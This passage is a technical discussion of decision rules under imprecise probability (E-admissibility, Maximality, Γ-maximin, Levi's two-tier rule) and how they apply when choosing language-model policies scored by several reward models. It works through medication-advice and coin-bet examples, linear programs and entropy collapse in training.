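These axioms do not require the set of probability functions to be convex, and Seidenfeld and colleagues argue that requiring convexity can lead to bad choices. Suppose one doctor puts the chance that a patient has an allergy at 0.4 and the chance of sun at 0.2, while another puts them at 0.6 and 0.8. Both consider the weather irrelevant to the allergy. One treatment suits allergic patients and another suits the rest. A third plan, for a fee of 0.01, gives the first treatment if it is sunny and the second if it is not. If the right treatment is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, each doctor values the third plan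 at 0.55 and their preferred treatment at 0.6. Under an equal blend of their opinions, both treatments are worth 0.5 but the third plan is still worth 0.55. The blend wrongly correlates the weather with the allergy, and so permits a plan that both doctors reject. Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, acknowledges these critics' objections but continues to endorse convexity.

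Leaving out blends of the reward models can be worse than including them. Suppose a developer considers only the two models on their own. A earns 1 under model 1 and 0 under model 2, B earns the reverse, and C earns 0.9 under both. E-admissibility rejects C because A earns more under model 1 and B earns more under model 2. If W also contains the equal weighting, E-admissibility permits C.

### Security as a second tier

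E-admissibility often permits several policies, so Levi allows a second criterion to choose among them. One such criterion is security, which can mean a policy's lowest expected value across the candidate reward models. The developer first removes every policy that is not E-admissible and then picks the remaining policy whose lowest expected value is highest.

In the medication example, the first tier leaves A and B, which both have a floor of 0.25, so the second tier cannot separate them. C has a higher floor of 0.4, but the first tier has already eliminated it. The second tier makes a difference if the policies are less symmetrical. Suppose B also gave some useful detail, so that it earned 0.3 under model 1 and 0.9 under model 2. B would rank first when w₁ ≤ 0.5625 and A when w₁ ≥ 0.5625, so both would still be E-admissible. B's floor would rise to 0.45 while A's stayed at 0.25, so the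 security rule would choose B.

Levi denies that this use of the worst case is pessimistic. The developer has used everything they believe about the weightings, found that it does not decide the matter, and turned to another feature of the policies that they care about. They do not conclude that the worst weighting is more likely to be right. Levi also allows people with other aims to use a second criterion other than security, and security itself can also mean the worst possible outcome. But he insists that E-admissibility comes first. In 1980 he still allowed Maximality in some special cases, but he withdrew the exception after criticism from Seidenfeld.

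The axiomatic defence covers only the first tier. A and B tie on security, but D ranks above A, so the combined rule violates independence, just as Γ-maximin does. The combined rule can also reverse its choice between A and C when options are added, since it picks C when those are the only two options.

### One linear program for each policy

To find out whether a policy is E-admissible, a developer can search for a weighting that puts it first. For C, the search is a linear program with two weights and a margin t:

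maximise t, subject to

(0.4w₁ + 0.4w₂) − (1w₁ + 0w₂) ≥ t

(0.4w₁ + 0.4w₂) − (0w₁ + 1w₂) ≥ t

w₁ + w₂ = 1

0.25 ≤ w₁ ≤ 0.75.

The first two constraints compare C with A and with B, so t is C's lead over its best rival, and C is E-admissible if the largest possible t is at least 0. Because the weights sum to 1, the constraints reduce to 0.4 − w₁ ≥ t and 0.4 − w₂ ≥ t. Adding them gives −0.2 ≥ 2t, so the largest possible t is −0.1, at w₁ = 0.5, and C is not E-admissible. The corresponding programs for A and B each give 0.35, at opposite ends of W, so both are E-admissible.

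Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual finds the mixture of A and B whose smallest lead over C is largest. This mixture is D, which beats C by 0.1 under every weighting. So when a policy fails the test with a negative margin, the dual also gives a mixed policy that is better than the rejected one.

*Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information* (Utkin and Augustin, 2005) gives a similar program that returns only a yes or a no. Each policy on the menu requires its own program. With 1,000 policies and five reward models, each program has six variables and 999 comparisons, not counting the limits on the weights. Estimating the 5,000 expected rewards they use is likely to take far more computation than solving the programs, because each estimate requires sampling and scoring many responses.

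These programs need no separate comparisons for mixed policies, because under any weighting at least one unmixed policy does as well as the best mixture. Identifying which mixed policies are E-admissible is harder. Jansen and colleagues prove that a mixed policy is E-admissible exactly when a single weighting puts every policy it uses in joint first place. D is E-admissible because A and B tie for first at w₁ = 0.5. With 20 policies there are 1,048,575 possible groups to test, but when a group fails, every larger group containing it can be skipped.

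### Working from past choices

Some developers can say which policies they have rejected but not which weightings of the reward models they accept. In principle, their choices can reveal the whole set of weightings they accept. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that for every weighting there is a menu of policies on which E-admissibility permits every option exactly when the set contains that weighting. For equal weights on two models, the menu is A, B and a policy worth 0.5 under both models.

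*Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use a finite record of choices to reject only the options that the record implies should be rejected. The method keeps every weighting under which each option the person rejected is worse than some option they did not reject. Suppose a developer once rejected a policy worth 0.6 under both models from a menu that also contained A and B. Then either A was better, which requires w₁ above 0.6, or B was better, which requires w₁ below 0.4. These weightings form two separate intervals, so the set is not convex, but it still implies that the developer should reject a policy worth 0.55 under both models if A and B are available.

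The method tests each interval with its own linear program. The number of programs can multiply with every rejected option, so ten rejected options, each with three unrejected alternatives that might have beaten it, can require 3¹⁰ = 59,049 programs for each new policy. If no weighting fits the past choices, they are inconsistent with E-admissibility.

### Potentially optimal policies

Many systems that act over a series of steps have too many policies to list. A Markov decision process models such a system as taking an action in each state, receiving a reward and moving to a new state with some probability. With 20 states and four actions in each, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, policies that always take the same action in the same state.

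When the reward function is uncertain, a policy is potentially optimal if it is optimal under at least one reward function in the feasible set. This is E-admissibility with reward functions in place of weightings. The feasible set can be the one in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*.

A developer can test whether a policy is E-admissible without listing its trillion alternatives. If the process continues indefinitely and rewards are discounted by a fixed factor at each step, a policy is optimal from every state exactly when departing from it for a single step never helps. Checking this takes three comparisons in each of the 20 states, or 60 in total. For a fixed policy, both sides of each comparison are linear in the rewards. If linear inequalities also describe the feasible set, one linear program can determine whether any reward function in the set makes the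 policy optimal.

The test is uninformative if the feasible set is too broad. For example, every policy is optimal under a reward function that gives every action the same reward, so if the set contains that function, every policy is potentially optimal.

### The rejected compromise

Many cautious developers will still object to the rejection of C. If W contains every weighting, the floors of A and B fall to 0. Under Levi's two-tier rule, the developer must then choose between A and B, either of which might be worthless, even though C is certain to earn 0.4.

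Defenders of E-admissibility can reply that a mixed policy, D, hedges better. D earns 0.5 under either model and is E-admissible, and the security rule ranks it above both A and B. Language models usually sample their responses at random, so a policy like D may be easy to implement.

Levi does not rely on this reply. He thinks menus rarely contain every mixture, and he rejects C even when no mixture is available. His position is harder to accept in that case, because D's advantage does not help a developer who cannot choose D, such as one who must treat all users who ask the same question alike. A developer who counts every bad medical answer as a separate failure would refuse D even if it were available. For both developers, the case against C depends on Levi's claim that at least one weighting must support a choice, and someone who values a guaranteed minimum for its own sake can reasonably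 deny that.

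## The case for Maximality

Maximality keeps C in the medication example because it rejects a policy only when a single alternative beats it under every weighting in W. A developer can therefore defend each rejection by naming that alternative.

### Rejection by unanimous agreement

Suppose the menu also includes F, which gives the same short answer as C but pads it with boilerplate. F earns 0.35 under model 1 and 0.3 under model 2, while C earns 0.4 under both. C is better under each model, so it is also better under every blend of them. Reviewers who disagree about how cautious to be can all accept replacing F with C.

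If the menu contains only A, B and F, E-admissibility rejects F, because under any weighting either A or B ranks above it. But a reviewer who gives model 1 a weight of 0.25 prefers F to A, and one who gives it 0.75 prefers F to B. The developer has no single replacement that both reviewers would prefer to F, so Maximality keeps F. If the mixed policy D is also available, Maximality rejects F too, because D beats F under both models.

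Bradley also treats the credal set as a committee and argues that if every member ranks one option above another, the choice should respect that ranking.

Walley's version of the argument concerns trades. In his account, which Troffaes follows, the lowest expected value of a gamble is the limit of what a person will pay for it. Exchanging F for C gains 0.05 if model 1 is right and 0.1 if model 2 is right, so the lowest expected gain is 0.0625, at w₁ = 0.75. The person would pay any price below that to make the exchange, which shows that they prefer C. They would pay nothing to exchange A for C or C for A, because either trade loses under some weighting. (For the same reason, the rule suits a developer who wants to keep a default until every candidate favours a change.)

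Agreement within W is only as reliable as W itself. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can share an error, and then they may agree on rejecting a good policy.

### Rankings with gaps

"Better under every weighting" ranks some pairs of policies and leaves others unranked. Standard expected utility theory does not allow such gaps, because its completeness axiom requires that a person can compare any two options. Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. In a later lecture, *Reason and Justice*, he distinguishes an optimal alternative, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which is not worse than any other. He argues that sound reasoning can end with a maximal alternative that is not optimal. None of A, B and C is optimal, since each loses to another under some weighting,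 but all three are maximal. Accepting any maximal option does not mean missing a best option when one exists, because Bradley proves that if a ranking is transitive and a menu contains optimal options, those are exactly the maximal ones.

Sets of reward models and rankings with gaps are closely related. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, consider preferences over lotteries that are transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. They keep full independence and a continuity axiom, under which preferences survive in the limit. Preferences satisfy these conditions exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that

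p is at least as good as q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

The theorem assumes that the possible outcomes form a compact metric space, which holds for any finite list of responses. If we again treat policies as lotteries and reward models as utility functions, someone who accepts every standard axiom except completeness compares policies as if they had a set of reward models and considered one policy at least as good as another exactly when every model in the set gives it at least as high an expected reward. Maccheroni's theorem, which supports Γ-maximin, also yields a set of utility functions, but it ranks policies by their lowest expected utility across the set, so it can compare policies even when the utility functions disagree.

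Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory, conceded in 1944 that a person might not always be able to decide between two alternatives. A 2002 draft of the 2004 paper, signed with the pseudonym Manolo Sr., quotes this remark and treats the theorem as a way to develop their suggestion that utility could have many dimensions.

The theorem does not guarantee a short list of reward models. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, find that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences under surprisingly weak conditions, but that requiring the set to be finite takes stronger ones. Any five reward models determine an incomplete ranking, but many incomplete rankings cannot be represented with only five.

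### Permission without endorsement

Bradley distinguishes two ways to read a permitted set. On the strong reading, every permitted option is recommended, and the person should be equally happy with any of them. On the weak reading, the rule only gives grounds for rejecting the options it excludes. He reads Maximality in the weak way. The options it leaves may be good in different respects, as in Robert Sugden's example of two racing cars. One car is faster and wins when the two race alone, while the other is more manoeuvrable and wins on a crowded track.

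He then looks for a sharper rule that could bear the strong reading, and tests the candidates against conditions that he finds compelling:

- Non-domination: reject an option if another is at least as good under every probability function and better under at least one.
- Contraction consistency: an option permitted on a menu stays permitted when the menu loses other options.
- Union consistency: an option permitted on each of two menus stays permitted on the combined menu.
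- Independence: the same condition on mixed menus that Seidenfeld and colleagues adopt.

Each of the sharper rules below breaks at least one of them. The last rule, minimax regret, finds the most each option could fall short of the best one under any probability function, and picks the option for which this is smallest.

| Rule | Conditions that it breaks, according to Bradley |
|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Non-domination, independence |
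| Γ-maximin after removing dominated options | Independence |
| E-admissibility | Union consistency |
| Γ-maximin among the E-admissible options | Union consistency, contraction consistency, independence |
| Minimax regret | Union consistency, contraction consistency |

Combining the committee's probabilities into a single function would give a complete ranking, but Bradley doubts that this could explain the preferences in Ellsberg's urn experiment, which a theory of imprecise probability should explain.

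Maximality, in the form Bradley gives it, satisfies all four conditions. This is weaker support than it may seem, because a rule that rejects few options has few chances to violate the conditions. A rule that permitted every option would fail only non-domination. Levi would also dispute the list, since he defends the pattern of choices that violates union consistency. Maximality also violates the axiom about mixed policies that Seidenfeld and colleagues use against C. Bradley sees no reason to accept that axiom, because it is unclear why the verdict on a larger menu that includes mixtures should matter to someone choosing from the smaller one.

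Bradley concludes that a reasonable choice must satisfy Maximality, but that satisfying it is not enough. He concedes that the rule keeps some almost dominated options that he would like to reject.

### When a candidate is indifferent

Two policies can tie under one of the reward models. For example, a model that scores only harmlessness may give the same score to two harmless answers of very different quality. Whether the better answer then eliminates the worse one depends on how an author defines Maximality.

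The strict version, used in earlier sections, rules out an option only if an alternative is better under every weighting. *Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities* (Carranza Alarcón and Nguyen, 2022) uses this version in machine learning. Bradley's weak version requires the alternative to be at least as good under every weighting and better under at least one. Troffaes takes an intermediate position. He first removes options that an alternative dominates state by state, then applies the strict test. He shows that Walley's definition gives the same verdicts under a mild technical condition, which every finite menu meets.

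Each row of the table below concerns a menu that contains only C, which scores (0.4, 0.4), and one other policy.

| Scores of the other policy | Weightings in W | Strict version | Troffaes and Walley | Weak version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2) | All weightings | Keep | Reject | Reject |
| (0.5, 0.1) | w₁ from 0.25 to 0.75 | Keep | Keep | Reject |

In the first row, the policies tie when model 1 has all the weight. In the second, they tie at w₁ = 0.75, where both are worth 0.4, and C is better at every other weighting in W. Troffaes's first step does not remove the policy compared with C in the second row, because that policy earns more than C under model 1.

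Under the weak version, a policy can also be E-admissible without being maximal. For example, the policy that scores (0.5, 0.1) ties for first at w₁ = 0.75, so it is E-admissible, but the weak version rejects it. Under the strict version, every E-admissible policy is maximal.

The same distinction arises for sets of utility functions. In the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, a person can strictly prefer p to q even though some functions in the set score them equally. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, identifies the preferences for which every function in a compact set scores p above q whenever the person strictly prefers p to q. When a person with such preferences chooses from a menu that includes all mixtures of its options, the maximal options are exactly those that at least one function ranks first. Evren compares this person to someone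 with several selves, any of whom might make the choice, and compares the person in Dubra and colleagues' theorem to a coalition that follows the Pareto rule.

### Testing policies in pairs

To find out whether ρ eliminates π under the strict version, a developer computes the lowest expected value of the difference between them:

min over w in W of Σᵢ wᵢ(vᵢ(ρ) − vᵢ(π)).

If the result is above 0, the developer can discard π. The expression is linear in the weights, so its minimum occurs at a corner of W. If W contains every weighting of five reward models, the corners are the five models, and each test takes five subtractions. With 1,000 policies there are 999,000 ordered pairs, so testing them all takes about five million subtractions, which is trivial for a computer.

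A test for E-admissibility must also search the interior of W, because the only weightings that favour a policy may lie there, as they do when C is worth 0.6. Each policy therefore needs the larger linear program described earlier. Carranza Alarcón and Nguyen say the E-admissible set is the harder of the two to compute.

The advantage is less clear when W has too many corners to list, because Maximality then requires linear programs too. By Troffaes's count, comparing n options in pairs takes up to n² − n small programs, while E-admissibility takes n larger ones. He suggests first discarding any option whose highest expected value is below another option's lowest, which takes only 2n programs. This pass removes F, which is worth at most 0.3375, because C is always worth 0.4. But it can miss policies that Maximality rejects. A policy that scores 0.1 less than A under both models is worth between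 0.15 and 0.65, so it survives, although A beats it everywhere in W.

Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Decision Making with Lower Previsions*, reduce the number of pairs to compare by sorting the options by expected value under one probability function from the credal set. An option can only be dominated by options above it, so the algorithm skips half the pairs, and the top option is maximal without any test. Each linear program can also stop early, because only the sign of its optimal value matters.

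They timed several methods on random problems with 16, 64 or 256 options and 4 or 64 states, averaging the times over 100 repetitions. The number of maximal options ranged from one to all of them. The sorted method was the fastest in every setting. Both it and an older pairwise method were about ten times as fast as methods that solve one large program per option. Troffaes's first pass sped up the large programs but slowed down the pairwise methods, probably because the pass itself solves so many programs. With 256 options and only one maximal, the first pass alone solves 511 programs, while the sorted method solves 255.

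The benchmark did not include a test for E-admissibility, so it does not show which rule takes less computation. The options also had random payoffs, whereas the scores of real policies are likely to be correlated across reward models.

Pairwise tests become impractical when the menu is too long to list. Carranza Alarcón and Nguyen study predictions that rank a set of labels, where ten labels allow 3,628,800 rankings and about 13 trillion pairs of rankings. They prove that, for a common measure of ranking error, the comparison between two rankings depends only on the pairs of labels that the rankings order differently. In an example with four labels, one test replaces six. For a Markov decision process, E-admissibility can be easier to apply, since the one-step test described earlier doesn't require listing the alternative policies.

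### Compromises that nobody ranks first

The usual objection to Maximality is that it permits policies, such as C, that no weighting ranks first. Troffaes raises it about the fifth bet in his coin example, which always pays 2.35. Choosing the second bet with probability 20% and the third with probability 80% gives an expected payoff of 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so he suggests that the fifth bet should perhaps not count as optimal.

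If the mixture is available, Maximality rejects the fifth bet too. Maximality and E-admissibility disagree only when the mixture is unavailable, and then the objection depends on an option that nobody can choose. Rejecting such middle options also makes E-admissibility violate union consistency.

Two reviewers who must agree on a policy would have a further reason to keep C. From best to worst, the first ranks the policies B, C, A at w₁ = 0.25, and the second ranks them A, C, B at w₁ = 0.75. If they reject C, they can choose only a policy that one of them ranks last.

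This reply is less persuasive when opinions are less divided, since a reviewer who gives the models equal weight ranks C last. But Maximality only leaves C on the list for a developer who cares about guaranteed reward, without recommending it.

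## Whether the three rules agree

In the medication example, Γ-maximin permits only C and E-admissibility permits only A and B, so no policy satisfies both rules. Maximality permits all three. In general, if W is closed, every policy that Γ-maximin or E-admissibility permits is also maximal.

### Why Maximality includes the other rules' choices

Suppose π is E-admissible, so it ranks first or joint first under some weighting w*. Maximality eliminates π only if some alternative is better than it under every weighting. No alternative is better than π under w*, so Maximality keeps π.

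For Γ-maximin, suppose instead that some alternative ρ is better than π under every weighting. If W is closed, it contains a weighting w⁻ at which ρ has its lowest value. Then

L(ρ) = V(ρ, w⁻) > V(π, w⁻) ≥ L(π).

So Γ-maximin prefers ρ and does not permit π. It follows that every policy it does permit is maximal.

Schervish and colleagues show that Γ-maximin can permit a policy that Maximality rejects if W is not closed. Suppose w₁ can be any value greater than 0.4 and at most 0.75. Policy A is worth w₁ and C is worth 0.4, so A is better under every weighting and Maximality rejects C. But A's value can be arbitrarily close to 0.4. If Γ-maximin uses that limit as A's lowest value, A and C tie, and Γ-maximin permits C.

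The inclusion also depends on the strict version of Maximality. Bradley, who uses the weak version, compares two bets on a coin that could have any bias. One pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and the other pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all do. Both are worth nothing if the coin never lands heads, so Γ-maximin permits both. Weak Maximality rules out the second bet, because it is never worth more than the first and usually worth much less. If the second bet also pays a penny whatever happens, Γ-maximin permits only that bet, even though on a fair coin it is worth about 1.1p and the first is worth 50p. E-admissibility and Maximality also permit the improved second bet, because it is the better bet if the coin never lands heads, so a choice that satisfies all three rules can still look poor.

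Troffaes proves that Γ-maximax, the optimistic counterpart of Γ-maximin, always picks an E-admissible option. Γ-maximax picks the option with the highest best-case expected value. At the weighting where that option is worth most, each rival is worth at most its own highest value, which is no greater than the chosen option's. The argument fails for Γ-maximin, because at the weighting where the chosen option is worth least, its rivals may be worth far more than their own lowest values.

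### Two options and six

E-admissibility and Maximality agree on any menu of two policies. If π has only one rival, it is maximal exactly when some weighting makes it at least as good as that rival, and the same weighting makes it E-admissible. This holds even if W is not closed or convex, but only for the strict version of Maximality, because the weak version treats ties differently.

Γ-maximin can still be stricter. Given A and C, it picks only C, while the other two rules allow both. But if W is closed, any policy Γ-maximin picks from a pair is maximal, and with only two policies, every maximal policy is also E-admissible.

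E-admissibility and Maximality can disagree when there is a third policy, because different weightings may favour a policy over different rivals. C is at least as good as A when w₁ is at most 0.4, and at least as good as B when w₁ is at least 0.6, so it is maximal but not E-admissible. Jansen and colleagues propose an intermediate rule that permits a maximal option only if the weightings that favour it over different rivals are within a distance the developer sets. For C, these weightings differ by at least 0.2 in w₁.

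Troffaes's coin example shows more ways the rules can disagree. In it, the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. The table includes interval dominance, the quick first test that compares one option's highest value with another's lowest.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lowest value | Highest value | Rules that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | E-admissibility, Maximality, interval dominance |
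| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | Γ-maximax, E-admissibility, Maximality, interval dominance |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | E-admissibility, Maximality, interval dominance |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Γ-maximin, Maximality, interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Bet 2 is best when the probability of heads is below 0.4, bet 3 when it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and bet 1 when it is above 2/3. Maximality rejects bet 6 because bet 1 is better at every probability in the range, even though bet 6 has a higher top payoff.

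Γ-maximin chooses bet 5 over bet 3 because bet 5's lowest value is higher, though only by 0.07. Bet 3 is worth more than bet 5, by as much as 0.35, whenever the probability of heads exceeds 0.35.

Bet 5 is the only bet that beats bet 4 at every probability, so Maximality would permit bet 4 if bet 5 were not available. E-admissibility would still reject bet 4, because at each probability either bet 2 or bet 3 is better.

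### Menus that include mixed policies

The mixed policy D is worth 0.5 under every weighting, so once it is available, all three rules reject C. Suppose the menu contains every mixture of A, B and C. A policy that follows A with probability α and B otherwise is worth

0.5 + (2α − 1)(w₁ − 0.5).

When w₁ = 0.5, all these mixtures tie for first place, so E-admissibility and Maximality permit A, B and every mixture of the two. Each mixture's lowest value is 0.5 − 0.25|2α − 1|, which is highest when α = 0.5, so Γ-maximin permits only D. All three rules reject any mixture that sometimes uses C, because replacing C with D improves the mixture under every weighting.

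A theorem of Walley's, which Schervish and colleagues restate, shows that E-admissibility and Maximality permit the same options whenever W is closed and convex and the menu contains every mixture of its options. Schervish and colleagues add that if an option is not best under any weighting, some mixture of E-admissible options beats it under every weighting.

For a finite list of unmixed policies, this follows from the dual linear program described earlier. Because W is closed, a policy that is not E-admissible falls short of the best rival at each point in W by at least some fixed amount, and a single mixed policy beats it by at least that amount everywhere in W.

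Whether the rules agree also depends on convexity. As the earlier example without blends showed, E-admissibility can reject C even when C earns 0.9 under both models. Maximality keeps C in that case, even if every mixture is available, because no mixture of A and B earns more than 0.9 under both models.

When the theorem applies, Γ-maximin's choice is E-admissible because it is maximal. If security means the lowest expected value, Levi's two-tier rule then selects the same options as Γ-maximin, because the options that maximize this value pass the first tier and the second tier selects them. The two rules can therefore disagree only when some mixtures are missing from the menu or W is not closed and convex.

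*Archimedean Choice Functions* also shows the importance of mixtures. A choice function that meets a continuity condition applies E-admissibility to some set of probability functions if and only if it satisfies an additional axiom about mixtures.

### Missing boundary points

Even with every mixture on the menu, E-admissibility and Maximality can disagree if W lacks part of its boundary. The example that Schervish and colleagues give translates into three policies and three reward models:

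| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

W contains the weightings with w₁ ≤ 1/3 and w₂ ≤ 2w₁, except those with w₂ = 2w₁ and w₁ ≤ 0.2. Z is worth 0.2 + w₂ − 2w₁, so within W it is worth less than X except where w₂ = 2w₁, when the two are equal. Those weightings all have w₁ above 0.2, which makes Y better than both. Z is therefore never the best option under any weighting in W, and E-admissibility rejects it.

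But Maximality permits Z, because no mixture of X and Y is better than Z under every weighting. X ties with Z on the part of the edge that W contains, and any mixture that includes some Y does worse than Z at weightings very close to the part that W leaves out.

Adding a single weighting, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), to W makes E-admissibility permit Z, because all three policies are worth 0.2 under that weighting. Maximality's verdicts stay the same on every menu, because they depend only on pairwise comparisons and the extra weighting doesn't change the result of any of them. Γ-maximin is even less sensitive, because it gives the same verdicts for an open set as for that set with its boundary added.

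This case is unlikely to affect a developer, because limits such as w₁ ≥ 0.25 include their endpoints and so produce a closed set. Schervish and colleagues also prove that the two rules agree if W is open, provided the menu consists of all mixtures of finitely many options.

### Whether training produces the right mixture

How much this agreement matters depends on whether a developer can use mixed policies. Nehring assumes they are always available, partly because a person could randomise in their head. A language model also randomises if it samples its responses rather than always returning the most probable one. But to beat C throughout W, a mixture of A and B must use A more than 30% and less than 70% of the time.

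Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) study nearly the same choice in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives, and the aim is to maximise the lower of the two totals. The best policy takes each of the first two actions half the time and averages 1.5 per step on both objectives. The least favourable weighting gives the objectives equal weight, so the first two actions tie. An algorithm that finds this weighting and then maximises the weighted reward may therefore always take the first action, which gives no reward on the second objective.

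Their remedy is to reward entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. With an entropy coefficient of 0.1, the first two actions each have a probability of about 49.8%, which approaches 50% as the coefficient shrinks. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a wider family of objectives that favour balanced results, and makes the related point that random policies can achieve combinations of rewards that no deterministic policy can.

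The KL penalty commonly used in training language models also preserves some randomness, but not necessarily in the right proportions. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimal policy for a single reward function R. In the notation used here, the probability of a response a to a given prompt is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/β).

Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep the odds they had in the starting model π₀. Suppose π₀ refers users to a doctor nine times as often as it gives full details, and the developer trains it on an equal blend of the two reward models. The blend gives both responses the same reward, so the odds stay at nine to one. Leaving short answers aside, the resulting mixture has a lowest value of 0.30, which is worse than C.

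The max-min objective can correct these odds. When referrals are too common, the worst-case weighting gives more weight to model 1, which raises the reward for full details. At the optimum, referrals and full details are equally common if β is below about 0.23. With a larger β, the weight on model 1 reaches its limit of w₁ = 0.75 before the odds are even.

Actual training may still remove the randomness. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the tendency to settle on one outcome to the expected-return objective itself. A KL penalty only opposes this tendency and needs careful tuning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with eight small, randomly generated base models and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.02). On average, 99.6% of the trained policies' outputs were valid, but entropy fell to 0.23, where 0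 means no randomness.

The training algorithm also matters. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that entropy collapses under GRPO, an algorithm for training language models, while the related algorithms DAPO and GSPO tend to preserve it. A max-min objective might resist this collapse better, because its worst weighting penalises a policy that settles on A or B alone. A developer who relies on D's guarantee should still sample many responses to the same prompt and count how often each kind of answer appears.

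### Adding and removing options

Bradley illustrates a violation of contraction consistency with a diner who orders chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, then switches to steak on hearing that the fish has run out. All three rules avoid such switches. Γ-maximin gives each policy a score that doesn't depend on the menu. E-admissibility permits a policy if some weighting ranks it first, and that weighting still ranks it first on any shorter menu that includes it. Maximality permits a policy if no alternative beats it under every weighting, which remains true when alternatives are removed.

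Γ-maximin and Maximality also satisfy union consistency, the condition about combining two menus, but E-admissibility does not. Bradley's example uses a coin of unknown bias and three bets, with payoffs for heads and tails of

l = (10, −5), m = (−5, 10), n = (0, 0).

Bet n is at least as good as l if the probability of heads is at most 1/3, and at least as good as m if it is at least 2/3. No probability meets both conditions, so E-admissibility permits n when only one of l and m is also available, but rejects it when both are. Minimax regret instead picks l over n and m over n in pairwise choices, but picks n from all three.

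Bradley counts the violation against E-admissibility, but Maximality produces the same pattern if every mixture is available. It permits n on a menu of l, n and their mixtures, and on a menu of m, n and their mixtures. Once l and m are both available, so is an equal mixture of them, which yields 2.5 either way and eliminates n. This does not violate union consistency, because neither smaller menu contained that mixture.

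Levi's two-tier rule violates contraction consistency as well. Take the same coin and the bets

t = (10, 0), u = (3, 3), v = (−1, 8).

When the menu contains only t and u, both are E-admissible, and the rule picks u because it has the higher floor. If v is added, u is no longer best at any probability, so the first tier leaves t and v. Their floors are 0 and −1, so the second tier picks t. The person doesn't choose v, but adding it moves them from a guaranteed 3 to a bet that may yield nothing.

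Allowing mixtures again changes the outcome. Following t about 47% of the time and v otherwise guarantees an expected payoff of about 4.2, so adding v now raises the guaranteed minimum.

### Nehring's defence of menu dependence

Nehring supports his claim that robust choice depends on context with an example that has three states. The states can stand for three reward models, where the developer knows nothing about how to weight them. Policy f earns 0 under every model, while policy g earns 3 under model 1 and −2 under models 2 and 3. Of two further policies, one earns 3 under model 2 and the other earns 3 under model 3, and each earns −2 under the remaining models.

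When all four options are available, any reason to choose g is an equally good reason to choose either of its counterparts. Choosing among those three at random gives an expected reward of −1/3 under every model, so f is the better choice.

The next case replaces the two counterparts with h, which earns 5 under model 1 and −5 under models 2 and 3. Subtracting g's rewards from every policy gives (−3, 2, 2) for f, (0, 0, 0) for g and (2, −3, −3) for h. Models 2 and 3 agree about every policy, so they can count as one, which leaves (−3, 2) for f and (2, −3) for h. Choosing between f and h with equal probability earns 0.5 less than g on average under every model, so the developer should choose g.

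The developer therefore chooses f over g from one menu and g over f from the other. To avoid this reversal, they would have to reject one of the assumptions behind it, by treating symmetrical options differently, refusing to randomise between equally good options, letting a reward common to every option affect the choice, or letting the choice depend on whether models that agree count as one or two.

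Nehring explains the reversal by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. If an apple is better than a pear, it remains better whatever other options are available. But someone who suspends judgement between f and g has no such fixed ranking of the two. They can only ask how well the competing probability functions support choosing a particular option from the available set, and the answer depends on what the set contains.

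Nehring illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager that has many rival gods. Following a faith is better than a secular life only if that faith's god has more than a 5% chance of existing. If there are more than 20 faiths and no evidence favours any of them, they cannot all meet this threshold, so he recommends a secular life. If a government bans every faith but one, this argument no longer applies.

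These examples weaken the case for treating union consistency as a requirement of rationality, but they do not specifically favour E-admissibility, which permits both f and g on both menus. Nehring also assumes that every mixture is available, in which case Maximality rejects n too. His argument is less useful to a developer who cannot randomise and wants to know why adding v should make them give up u for t.

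## How the verdicts depend on the candidates and their scales

Γ-maximin ranks two policies the same way whatever other policies are available, but it may rank them differently when the reward models change, even if only their units do. Suppose policy X scores 2 under model 1 and 5 under model 2, policy Y scores 4 and 3, and W contains every weighting of the two models. Γ-maximin picks Y, because Y's lowest score is 3 and X's is 2. Any one of the three changes in the table makes it pick X.

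| Change | X | Y | Lowest for X | Lowest for Y | Γ-maximin | E-admissibility and Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 5) | (4, 3) | 2 | 3 | Y | X, Y |
| Multiply model 2's scores by 0.4 | (2, 2) | (4, 1.2) | 2 | 1.2 | X | X, Y |
| Subtract 2 from model 2's scores | (2, 3) | (4, 1) | 2 | 1 | X | X, Y |
| Add a third model | (2, 5, 1) | (4, 3, 0) | 1 | 0 | X | X, Y |

E-admissibility and Maximality permit both policies in every row, because model 1 always ranks Y first and model 2 always ranks X first. Their verdicts are stable here partly because neither rule ever chooses between X and Y.

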